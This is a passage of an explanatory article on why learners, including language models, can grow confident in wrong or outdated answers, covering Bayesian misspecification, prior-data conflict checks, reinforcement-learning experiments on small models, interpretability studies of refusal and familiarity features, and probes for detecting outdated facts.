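A quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence predicts which false hypothesis will win. For a true distribution $P$ and a hypothesis $Q$ it is

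$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

and it equals the extra log loss, on average, from predicting with $Q$ instead of $P$. For the fair coin the divergence is 0.0872 per flip for the hypothesis of 0.3 and 0.0204 for 0.6. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.) The difference, 0.0668, is the average amount that each flip adds to the logarithm of the odds. After 100 flips the expected log-odds are about 6.7, or roughly 800 to 1.

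Individual runs vary a lot around that average. After 100 flips, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 6.3, and about one run in seven favours 0.3 instead. A run with 40 heads in 100 flips gives odds of about 350 to 1 for 0.3, so the learner may also be very confident in the worse of its two hypotheses. By 1,000 flips, fewer than one run in a thousand favours 0.3.

The same thing happens well beyond coins. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior (the learner's probabilities after the evidence) ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, even if none of them is true. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gave conditions under which the posterior gathers around the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, even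 when the learner considers infinitely many hypotheses. Roughly, the prior must give enough probability to hypotheses near that one, and the full set of hypotheses must not be too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) used examples to show that the usual assumption about the prior is not enough when every hypothesis is false.

How much harm this does depends on how far the winning hypothesis is from the truth. The coin learner ends up giving heads a 60% probability. If that were correct, its log loss would average 0.673 per flip, and its actual loss is 0.714. That gap is tiny compared with the one for the model that was 99% sure of Francis. Statisticians often want a learner to settle on the least bad hypothesis, because a straight line can usefully summarize a slightly curved relationship. But the posterior probability measures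 only how a hypothesis compares with the listed alternatives, so even a terrible approximation can have a posterior of 99.9%.

### Equally wrong hypotheses

A learner can come to favor one of two hypotheses that are equally far from the truth. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) gives an example called Berk's paradox. The coin is fair again, and the learner considers two probabilities of heads, 0.45 and 0.55. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.55 by $0.55/0.45$, or about 1.22, and each tail divides them by the same number. The odds therefore depend only on the surplus of heads over tails.

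Over a long series of flips, that surplus wanders, and its typical size is the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips it is typically about 100 in one direction or the other, which gives odds of about 500 million to 1. In about 88% of such series, the learner ends up more than 95% sure of one hypothesis, although neither is closer to the truth. It may later become just as sure of the other. Berk's paper also contains an example in which the posterior never settles.

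Applied statisticians have seen this with real data. Biologists who use Bayesian methods to infer species' family trees from genetic sequences had long noticed that particular trees received suspiciously high probabilities. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) attributes this to comparing models that are nearly equally wrong, where the method assigns high probability to one and rejects the rest. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar behaviour in well-known work in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model received almost all the probability although other measures of fit showed no large difference between the candidates.

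### Failing to find the least bad hypothesis

Misspecification can make a learner's certainty wrong even when its estimate is right. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives the example of a learner that estimates an average from noisy measurements and assumes the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With enough data, its estimate is right whatever the real noise is, but it calculates the width of its 95% interval from the assumed noise. If the real standard deviation is 3, the interval contains the true average only 49% of the time, and that share falls towards zero as the real noise grows.

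The posterior can also move away from the best available hypothesis as data accumulate. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed this with simulated data that a flat line describes well. They tossed a fair coin for each point. On heads, they picked $x$ at random between −1 and 1 and set $y$ to random noise around zero. On tails, they placed the point exactly at (0, 0).

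Their learner fitted polynomial curves of various degrees and assumed equal noise everywhere, when in fact half the points had none. The flat line $y = 0$ was the closest of its hypotheses to the truth and had a substantial prior probability. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to ever more complicated curves, which made poor predictions. This happened because Bayes' rule favours low log loss, and an average of many wiggly curves can have a lower log loss than any single curve, even though the average is further from the true line.

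Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to make the learner respond less to each piece of evidence. They raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate, so in odds form

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\eta}$$

An $\eta$ of 1 gives the ordinary rule, and an $\eta$ of 0 means the learner never updates. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ by testing how well each value would have predicted each data point from the ones before it. It chose about 0.4 for 100 points of the simulated data. In their experiments, SafeBayes did much better than ordinary Bayes when the noise assumption was false and hardly worse when it was true. They add that further study is needed to find out whether similar failures occur in real data.

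A lower learning rate slows the growth of confidence in a wrong hypothesis but does not add the missing correct one. With $\eta = 0.4$, the odds in favour of 0.6 after 100 balanced flips of the fair coin would be 14 to 1 instead of 794 to 1. After 250 flips they would reach 794 to 1.

### Checking the data against the prior

Contrary evidence does not always make a learner less certain, even when the truth is among its hypotheses. Suppose a learner's prior for some quantity is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it measures the quantity once with an instrument whose error is also normal with standard deviation 1. If the reading is 1, the posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If the reading is 10, the posterior mean is 5, and the standard deviation is still 0.71. A value of 5 is very implausible under both the prior and the measurement, but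 the posterior's standard deviation does not depend on the reading.

The statistician George Box argued that scientists need a separate step to catch such cases. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), he divided scientific learning into estimation, which Bayes' rule handles, and criticism. In criticism, the analyst calculates how probable different data sets were before any data came in, then checks whether the actual data would have been surprising. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, recommended using the posterior only after such a check had failed to discredit the model. Box (1982) wrote that Bayes "completely solves the problem of estimation" but cannot handle the essential part of criticism because it takes the model as given.

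In the example of the two readings, the learner should have expected a reading within about 1.4 of zero (the combined standard deviation of the quantity and the error). A reading of 10 is seven standard deviations from zero. The chance of a reading that extreme is less than one in a hundred billion, so the analyst has good reason to doubt the prior, the instrument or both.

In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) distinguish two reasons why data can be surprising. Either no hypothesis in the model fits the data, in which case collecting more won't help, or some hypothesis fits but the prior gave it very little probability. They call the second case *prior-data conflict*, and enough data can overcome it. Their check reduces the data to the summary that matters for the hypotheses, such as the number of heads, and calculates the probability, under the prior, of a summary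 at least as improbable as the one observed.

In one of their examples, the prior mean for the success rate is about 20%, but nine out of ten trials succeed. The check gives a probability of 0.000117, which is strong evidence that the prior and the data conflict. Applying Bayes' rule to the same numbers raises the expected rate from 20% to 40%, but the standard deviation only from 7.8 to 8.2 percentage points. The learner's uncertainty has barely increased, and the true rate in the simulation, 90%, is still far outside the plausible range under the updated distribution.

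Evans and Moshonov prefer collecting more data to adjusting the prior after the fact, and they show how to calculate how much is enough. With 437 trials, this prior is guaranteed to shift the most probable rate by no more than 5 points. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes another option, in which the analyst sets up a series of progressively weaker priors beforehand and moves along it until the conflict disappears.

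The coin learner's model is wrong, and checking its predictions against the flips would show this. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, the learner is all but certain that the probability of heads is 0.6 rather than 0.3, with odds of about $10^{29}$ to 1. But a coin with a heads probability of 0.6 should give about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of 15, so 500 is more than six standard deviations too low, which rules out 0.6 as well. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the check is less decisive, since a 0.6 coin gives 50 heads or fewer about 3% of the time.

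These checks need a prior that someone has written down. A language model's prior is spread over billions of weights, and nobody has a list of the hypotheses it covers. If a model keeps giving an old answer after reading a news article, it may have started with a very strong prior, or it may be updating too little on the article. We can't tell which from its answer alone.

### An experiment with a known prior

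In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by writing all the training text themselves. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text-based puzzle games, so they knew exactly how often each rule held in the training data.

In each game, obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit from a room. Next to the chest lie two tools, a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a small share $v$ of cases the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Any failed attempt produces the word "nothing", which could mean bad luck or a changed rule. After $k$ failures of the key, the probability that the rule has changed is

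$$\pi(k) = \frac{v}{v + (1-v)\,0.2^k}$$

A failure is certain if the rule has changed and has a 20% chance if it hasn't, so each failure multiplies the odds of a change by five. For a rule that changes 5% of the time, the odds start at 1:19 and rise to 5:19, 25:19 and 125:19 after one, two and three failures. The probability of a change rises from 5% to 21%, 57% and 87%.

A scripted player produced the games. It tried the key first and, after each failure, switched to the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$. A model that predicted this text perfectly would switch at the same rates, and the trained models came very close. For the 5% rule, they gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Models that had seen a rule often were within two percentage points of $\pi(k)$ on average, and they switched more readily on rules that changed more often. When a rule appeared in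 only 900 games, the models' probabilities moved less with each failure, the opposite of what one might expect for a less familiar rule.

So a network trained only to predict text can combine a prior with evidence almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. But the scripted player had already done the calculation, and the text showed the right amount of doubt after every failure, which ordinary news articles rarely do.

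Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model itself plays the game and training makes the winning choices more likely. They expected RL to make a model either less responsive, because most wins come from using the key, or more responsive, because switching at the right moment also wins. The table gives their results for the 5% rule and the chance of winning, calculated from the game's rules, if the next attempt is the last.

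| Failures of the key | Probability that the rule changed | Probability on the hammer, before RL | Probability on the hammer, after RL | Chance of winning, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | 54%, 59% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | 47%, 52% |

To have the best chance of winning, a player on its last attempt should always use the hammer when the probability of a change exceeds 44% and never use it when the probability is lower. RL moved the models towards this all-or-nothing policy from both sides. On new problems, it closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base models and the best possible play.

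RL also broke the match between the models' probability for the hammer and the chance of a change. That probability is now too low after one failure and too high after two. The reward depended only on which tool the model used, so it did not favor preserving that match. The models might still represent the true odds internally, but the experiment measured only their choices, and their output no longer reveals those odds.

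### When the training text rarely shows a switch

The models in that experiment had seen many well-timed switches. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made these switches rarer by having a stubborn player, who kept using the key until it had failed four times, play most of the games. After two failures, the players chose the hammer in between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 decisions, depending on the mix. The probability that the rule had changed was 57% in every mix, but the models chose the hammer only about as often as the players in their training text had.

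When the text showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions, RL usually corrected this. Nine of ten runs learned to switch if the model practised each problem in small groups of attempts. When the text showed it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it on the standard budget of about 100,000 attempts. RL cannot reward a choice the model almost never makes, and it kept rewarding the key. The small initial probability of choosing the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half, so these models responded even less to the evidence after training.

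Rarity matters so much because of how their training method, GRPO, works. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from that group. Training on a group therefore encourages switching only if at least one attempt switches and succeeds. If $q$ is the chance that a single attempt does so, the chance that a group of $N$ attempts contains at least one such attempt is $1-(1-q)^N$.

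The expected number of successful groups in a run is the sum of these chances over all its groups, and it can be calculated before RL begins. A run with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of learning to switch. The chance was about one in ten with 10 expected successful groups and about nine in ten with 80. Large groups did badly because they allowed too few successes. With groups of 256, the standard budget covers only 400 problems. About 20 of these have a changed rule, so at most about 20 groups can succeed, and only one of ten runs learned to switch. When the models practised the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs learned to switch.

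The 90 failures were therefore partly due to too few training attempts. At a switch rate of 1 in 232 decisions, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated the training with four and eight times as many attempts, and 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, almost exactly the number predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, they estimate that half the runs would succeed with about 40 times the standard number of attempts.

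In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for all nine test rules or for none. In one successful run, the model never tried the other tool for one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. If larger models behave similarly, training on a few kinds of changed facts might help with others, but nobody has tested this.

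That extrapolation calls for caution. The models had between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, so even the largest was less than a tenth the size of the smaller OLMo 2 model. Their language had only 108 words, and they knew no facts about the real world and had no way to say that they were unsure. They also learned about changes only from their own failed actions, whereas the user with the news article gives a model someone else's claim, which it has to decide whether to trust. The small models do allow a clean test of cause and effect, because the researchers changed one feature of the training text at a time and knew the right probability at every step. Within the range tested, model size made no detectable difference to the number of successful groups required, but the fitted formula failed when the researchers used it to predict results for a size left out of the fit.

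The researchers also ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose prior comes from ordinary text. They described the games in plain English and told the model that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After one failure, the final version of the model switched tools 95% of the time where its prior for the usual tool was weak and 74% of the time where it was strong. Part of that difference existed before any failure, because the model was already less inclined to use the other tool where its prior was strong. The model won only 60% of whole games under the normal rules, mostly because it replied with invalid moves, so the researchers could not repeat the RL experiment on it.

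## What happens inside a language model when it recalls an outdated fact?

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues had an answer key for their small models, but nobody has one for a model trained on ordinary text. Researchers can still record such a model's internal activity while it answers, look for patterns that accompany particular kinds of question, and alter those patterns to see whether the answer changes. Two such studies suggest how a model comes to answer a question instead of declining it.

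### Familiar names switch off a refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's internal activity with about 30 million *features*. Each feature is active on only a small share of text, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. The researchers then traced which features raise or lower the activity of others as the network produces an answer.

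In one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model apologised and said it had no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology, and these features seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and it replied "Basketball". The researchers then artificially increased the activity of the familiarity features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

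The mechanism can also go wrong without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The familiarity features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. So a familiar name can switch off the refusal even when the model has no reliable answer.

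This account is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Even when they raised the "unknown name" features, the model did not refuse the question about Jordan.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the smallest Gemma, one feature was active on the real film "12 Angry Men" and another on the invented title "20 Angry Men". Raising the unknown-name feature made the chat version of that model refuse almost all of 100 questions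 about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Part of the effect came through attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. Later parts of the network drew less on the name, and so retrieved fewer facts about it.

The two studies' results suggest an explanation for confident outdated answers, although neither study tested a fact that had changed. The words "pope" and "Vatican" are just as familiar after a succession as before it. If familiarity switches off the refusal, this mechanism would not stop the model from giving the former pope's name. This is an inference, but it fits the closest test that Ferrando and colleagues ran, on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often. Unlike a new song, which usually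 has a new title, a new pope doesn't change the wording of the question "Who is the Pope?"

### Old answers and invented ones

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) did test changed facts in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, the source of the definition of drift given earlier. (The paper is also listed as *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*.) The researchers took 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database, with the dates on which each answer started and stopped being correct. The facts cover heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. They turned these facts into 3,511 questions, each about a particular year between 2010 and 2026, and put them to six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

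They sorted the answers mainly into five kinds. The examples come from Llama 2, whose cutoff is September 2022.

| Kind of answer | Changed since the cutoff? | What the model names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney, for the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 (it was Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of PSG in 2026 (it is Luis Enrique) |
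| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (it was Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Someone who never held the post | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (it is Jelavić) |

The paper's scoring rules define stale recall more narrowly than its introduction does. Under those rules, a model that names Francis as pope in June 2025 gives an obsolete-current answer rather than stale recall, because Francis was still pope at the cutoff. Stale recall in this narrow sense is wrong even by the standard of the training text. The small OLMo 2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested gave similar answers, mostly naming holders from well before their cutoff.

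Invented answers (confabulations) outnumbered old ones in all six models. The paper's counts add up to 2,139 confabulations and 850 old answers about changed facts (454 stale recalls and 396 obsolete-current answers). Many of the questions concern obscure posts, which probably explains much of this difference. Refusals and unusable replies together made up only 1% to 11% of each model's output. The models rarely declined to answer even when they had nothing to recall, so any default refusal they have must be weak on questions like these.

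### How confident are the old answers?

The models were most confident in correct answers, with an average entropy of 1.12, less confident in stale recalls (1.99) and least confident in confabulations (2.93). If these values are in nats, as in the entropy formula given earlier, 1.99 is the entropy of an even spread over about seven options, far from the near-certainty of the outdated model in the pope example.

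But individual stale recalls vary widely in entropy. Elbadry and colleagues found that 31% of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer. The figure would be 50% if the two groups were equally confident, so entropy helps to tell them apart, but not reliably. Their filter, which flagged answers with entropy above the 80th percentile, missed 55% of stale recalls on average, ranging from 37% for Llama 3.1 to 72% for Qwen 2.5, although Qwen produced only 18 stale recalls.

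Many stale answers are therefore confident, but many are not. The paper also describes stale answers as perfectly self-consistent across repeated samples. This is hard to reconcile with their average entropy of 1.99, since a model that spreads its probability so widely should often give different answers. The paper doesn't report average entropy for the other two kinds of wrong answer. One of these, the obsolete-current answer, is the closest match to the pope example. The model may well be more confident in these answers than in stale recall, because it is naming the latest holder in its training text.

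### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues then asked whether anything inside the models distinguishes facts that have changed from facts that have not. They used a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers $h$ (4,096 of them in the Llama 2 model they used). The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

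$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training the probe sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the model's activity predicts the label, but not that the model uses that sum. The probe may rely on anything that tends to accompany the label.

The labels came from Wikidata and each model's cutoff date. A question counted as drifted if the correct holder in the year it named had taken over after the cutoff. This creates an easy shortcut, because only a question about a year after the cutoff can be drifted, and the year appears in the question. Elbadry and colleagues noticed this and restricted training and testing to later years. The probe's AUROC fell from between 0.94 and 0.98 to between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model. They compared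 it with existing methods on the same questions:

| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC for drift |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | The spread of probability over possible tokens | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | The spread of meanings over ten sampled answers | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy probe | An estimate of that spread from internal activity | 0.57 |
| SAPLMA | A small network trained to tell true statements from false ones | 0.53 |
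| CCS | A direction that separates true from false, found without labels | 0.54 |
| Small network trained on drift labels | Internal activity | 0.82 |
| Linear probe trained on drift labels | Internal activity | 0.89 |

The small network in the second-to-last row has the same design as SAPLMA, so its jump from 0.53 to 0.82 comes from the drift labels, not from a better classifier. None of the methods in the first five rows was designed to detect drift, so their poor results are unsurprising.

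The near-chance scores seem inconsistent with the entropy figures. Confabulations about changed facts have an entropy of 2.93 and correct answers one of 1.12, so entropy ought to separate changed facts from unchanged ones quite well. It probably failed to because the models were also wrong about most of the unchanged facts. Wrong answers in a further category, which the paper uses to balance the groups but does not analyse, make up between 46% and 76% of each model's total. If the comparison included these, entropy would have been high in both groups. The scores would then show only that entropy can't distinguish a changed fact from one the model never learned. Entropy could still help to tell a stale answer from a correct one, and the 31% figure suggests that it has some use for this.

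### What does the probe pick up?

The two-worlds argument implies that a model's internal activity is the same whether or not a given fact changed after the model's training cutoff. An AUROC of 0.89 must therefore come from clues about how likely the fact was to change, or from traces of the change in the training text.

Expected turnover is an obvious clue. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about coaches and 1,000 about owners, all set three years after the cutoff. Coaches change every two years on average and owners every twenty. The rate formula given earlier predicts that 777 of the coaching posts and 139 of the companies will have changed hands. A program that flags every question about a coach, and no others, catches 777 of the 916 changed facts (85%) and wrongly flags 223 of the 1,084 unchanged ones (21%). Its AUROC is

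$$\frac{1 + 0.85 - 0.21}{2} = 0.82$$

although it contains no information about any particular coach or company. The rates are invented, but the result is close to the scores in the paper. Elbadry and colleagues tested their probe on facts that it had not seen in training, but these were of the same four kinds, so it could have learned which kinds change often. Their comparison includes no baseline that uses only the kind of fact and the year in the question.

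Models do represent something like how likely a fact is to change. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to tell changeable kinds of fact, such as who holds an office, from fixed ones, such as a place of birth. On kinds of fact it had not been trained on, the probe was right 74% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the comparison. A simple classifier that used only the wording of the question templates was right 60% to 64% of the time. Llama 2 was one of the models in both studies.

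The models in *MuLan* were also less confident about changeable facts. The base version of Llama 2 gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.55 on fixed facts with one right answer and 0.28 on changeable ones. Its accuracy score was also lower on changeable facts, at 27 compared with 59, so the lower confidence may partly reflect poorer knowledge. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026), a later reproduction, found the same pattern in newer models. The largest Gemma 3 model in that study averaged 0.87 on fixed facts and 0.77 on changeable ones.

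On another dataset, DynamicQA, Dey and colleagues found slightly *higher* confidence for facts labelled as temporal. But DynamicQA labels facts as temporal based on Wikipedia edit counts, and more than half of its temporal facts had only one more edit than a static fact. An edit may just correct a mistake, and some of the questions ask who directed a film, which doesn't change. *MuLan*'s labels seem more trustworthy, and the results on that dataset suggest that models are slightly less confident about the kinds of fact that change.

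Time since the cutoff is another clue to whether a fact has changed. Even among questions about years after the cutoff, a fact is more likely to have changed by 2026 than by 2024. In a graph by Elbadry and colleagues, the probe's score stays negative for old changes and crosses zero near each model's cutoff. But if the correct answer is someone who took office in 2024, the question has to name 2024 or a later year, so the score may partly reflect the year in the question.

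Finally, the training data can contain traces of changes that take effect after the official cutoff. A club may announce next season's coach in March, and a little text written after the cutoff may end up in the data. Changes soon after the cutoff would then be easier to detect than later ones.

### The same question, two models

To test whether a probe responds to the question or to what the model has stored, Elbadry and colleagues picked facts that had changed between the cutoffs of two models. They gave both models identical questions and scored each model with its own probe. Across twelve pairs of models, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time. They conclude that nothing about the questions can explain this difference, since both models got the same ones, and that the probe must detect what each model has stored.

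This doesn't follow, because each probe was trained on labels that depended on its own model's cutoff. Two alarms, one set to ring for any year after 2022 and the other for any year after 2024, would respond differently to a card marked 2023 only because they were set differently. Two probes that tracked only elapsed time could also produce the observed result, since more time has always passed since the earlier cutoff than since the later one.

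Elapsed time is a weaker explanation when the cutoffs are close together. Mistral and Llama 3.1 have cutoffs three months apart, yet the earlier model scored higher on 99.2% of 128 questions. The later model may have learned about changes from those three months, which could explain part of the difference.

Overlap with the training data may also explain some of the probes' disagreement. Elbadry and colleagues trained each probe on 80% of the facts, but the comparison of Llama 2 with Qwen 2.5 uses 985 questions, apparently nearly all those in the dataset whose labels differ between the two models. Many of these questions were probably in the training data of one or both probes, in some cases with opposite labels. If so, the disagreement partly reproduces the labels the probes were trained on.

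A more convincing test would check whether the probe still ranks changed posts above unchanged ones among questions of one kind about one year, such as football coaches in 2025. If the probe relies on how often that kind of post changes hands and how much time has passed, its AUROC should fall close to 0.5.

### A separate direction?

The paper's boldest claim is that drift has its own direction in a model's activity, perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty. If so, methods based on those two directions could not detect drift. A probe's weights $w$ define a direction, and the cosine of the angle between two perpendicular directions is 0. The cosines between the drift probe and the other two were at most 0.14 in absolute value.

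Small cosines are weak evidence, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Elbadry and colleagues therefore also deleted the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activity and trained a new drift probe on what was left. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.001. But the same kind of deletion also made almost no difference to the correctness and uncertainty probes (at most 0.008), even though their scores are clearly correlated. The activity seems to hold the same information in many places, so a new probe can still find it after one or two directions are deleted. Deleting ten directions instead of one gave similar results for drift.

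They also computed directions without training, by subtracting the average activity for one group of answers from the average for another. The drift and uncertainty directions computed this way did overlap, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.60. They attribute the overlap to other features that a trained probe learns to ignore, which may be right. Still, the evidence shows only that a trained probe can predict drift labels without using the uncertainty direction, not that drift and uncertainty are unrelated inside the model.

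### Does the model use the signal?

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether the drift direction affects answers. They calculated the direction for heads of government, as the difference between a model's average activity on stale answers and on correct ones, and then removed it while the models answered. None of Llama 2's 300 answers changed, and in three other models between 4% and 9% did. If a model used this direction to distinguish current facts from outdated ones, removing it should have changed more answers.

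Adding the direction had a larger effect. At a strength equal to the average size of the activity, it lowered the stale answer's score in all five models tested. In Llama 2 the score fell by 3.5, which cuts the odds of that answer by a factor of about 33 against any token whose score stays the same. The true current holder's score rose by only 0.03 in Llama 2, by less than 1 in three other models, and by 4.0 in the larger Gemma. Such a rise can't mean that a model learned of the succession, though its training text may mention the successor as a deputy or a rival candidate.

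The same push also tended to weaken correct answers and invented ones. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the direction represents "holder competition" rather than staleness itself. Holder competition is the degree to which other possible names became active while the model retrieved its answer. This reading fits the turnover explanation, since a post with eight holders in the training text offers more competing names than a post with two. It fits less well with the paper's claim that the probe tracks whether a fact is still valid.

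The paper also argues that models retrieve stale and invented names in the same way, which would explain why confidence can't separate them. As evidence, it measures how much each layer's MLP, a block of artificial neurons that retrieves facts, adds to the score of the chosen answer. The resulting profiles for stale and invented answers had correlations of 0.82 to 0.997. But similar average profiles can hide differences, and a second probe separated stale answers from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. Their average entropy also differed.

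Further evidence suggests that recalling and guessing are different processes. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* They disrupted a model's information about the subject of a question, then restored the original activity in one place at a time to see which places brought the answer back. The middle layers at the last word of the subject's name mattered most for memorised facts, while the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for guesses. Using these patterns, a small classifier distinguished memorised facts, guesses, answers based on surface clues (such as a Korean-sounding name) and ordinary text with 72% to 78% accuracy, where chance is 25%.

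The memorised facts that Saynova and colleagues studied were all correct, not outdated. But an outdated answer is also memorised, so it should leave similar traces in the model. Those traces would help distinguish it from an invented answer, but not from a memorised answer that is still true.

### Larger and newer models

These experiments don't measure the rate of stale answers in the leading models of 2026, and Elbadry and colleagues say it is an open question whether their main result holds at that scale. The two Gemma 2 models have the same cutoff and gave similar numbers of wrong answers about changed facts, 257 for the smaller model and 262 for the larger. Old names made up 27% of these answers in the smaller model and 48% in the larger one, and the rest were inventions. A larger model remembers more, so when a fact has changed, it more often has an old answer to give. If this pattern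 continues, leading models' errors about changed facts would be mostly stale answers rather than inventions, but two small models are very little evidence.

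## Are familiar things that have changed more misleading than unfamiliar things?

The feature studies suggest that familiar names switch off a model's default refusal. If so, a known word with a new meaning should cause more confident errors than a word the model has never seen, because the model can answer using the old meaning but may be less certain about an unseen word.

The closest test of this prediction is Wu and Xiao's *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026). They gave models multiple-choice questions about terms that a document or community defines in its own way, with and without the definition. The questions come from a made-up vocabulary, commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange.

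### A contract that narrows a word

One of the contracts is a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the definition, the distributor doesn't have to report a confusingly similar name that isn't in Exhibit A, because the duty covers only the listed names. When asked whether the distributor must report such a name, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly only when it was given the definition.

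As in the two-worlds argument, the same clause could appear word for word in a contract that defines trademarks broadly, so the clause alone isn't enough to determine the answer. But contracts usually capitalise the terms they define, so the capital T suggests that the contract defines the term, but doesn't show how. A careful reader would look up the definition, or at least be less sure of the answer.

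Many systems give a model only a few retrieved passages from a long document. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval experiments on contracts, those passages included the relevant definition 29% to 44% of the time.

### Redefined words and invented words

The made-up vocabulary belongs to a fictional trading desk and restaurant group. Wu and Xiao decided in advance whether each term would be a common word with a new meaning, an invented word, or a common word with its usual meaning. The table shows how often two models chose a wrong answer from four options without seeing the definition.

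| Kind of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Both models did worst on the redefined words rather than the invented ones, which suggests that rarity was not the main difficulty. They did better on invented words than random guessing, which would be wrong 75% of the time, so they could often work out what an invented word meant, or at least which option was most plausible.

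Part of the gap comes from the test's design. The new meanings were chosen to conflict with the usual ones, so a model that falls back on the usual meaning will often be wrong, while an invented word has no usual meaning to fall back on. The gap is also smaller on a larger set of 761 questions, which has the same invented and usual-meaning words but more redefined ones. DeepSeek got 36% of the questions about redefined words wrong on that set, compared with 44% on the smaller one.

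The answer keys are another weakness, because a language model drafted them. Wu and Xiao had two models check 20 questions from each source. Both checks supported the key for 18 of the made-up vocabulary questions and 13 of the contract questions, but for only 3 of the Reddit questions and 5 of the exchange questions. Wu and Xiao treat the Reddit and exchange sets as exploratory because their sources often allow more than one answer. The results below come from the vocabulary and contract sets.

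### Errors that repeat

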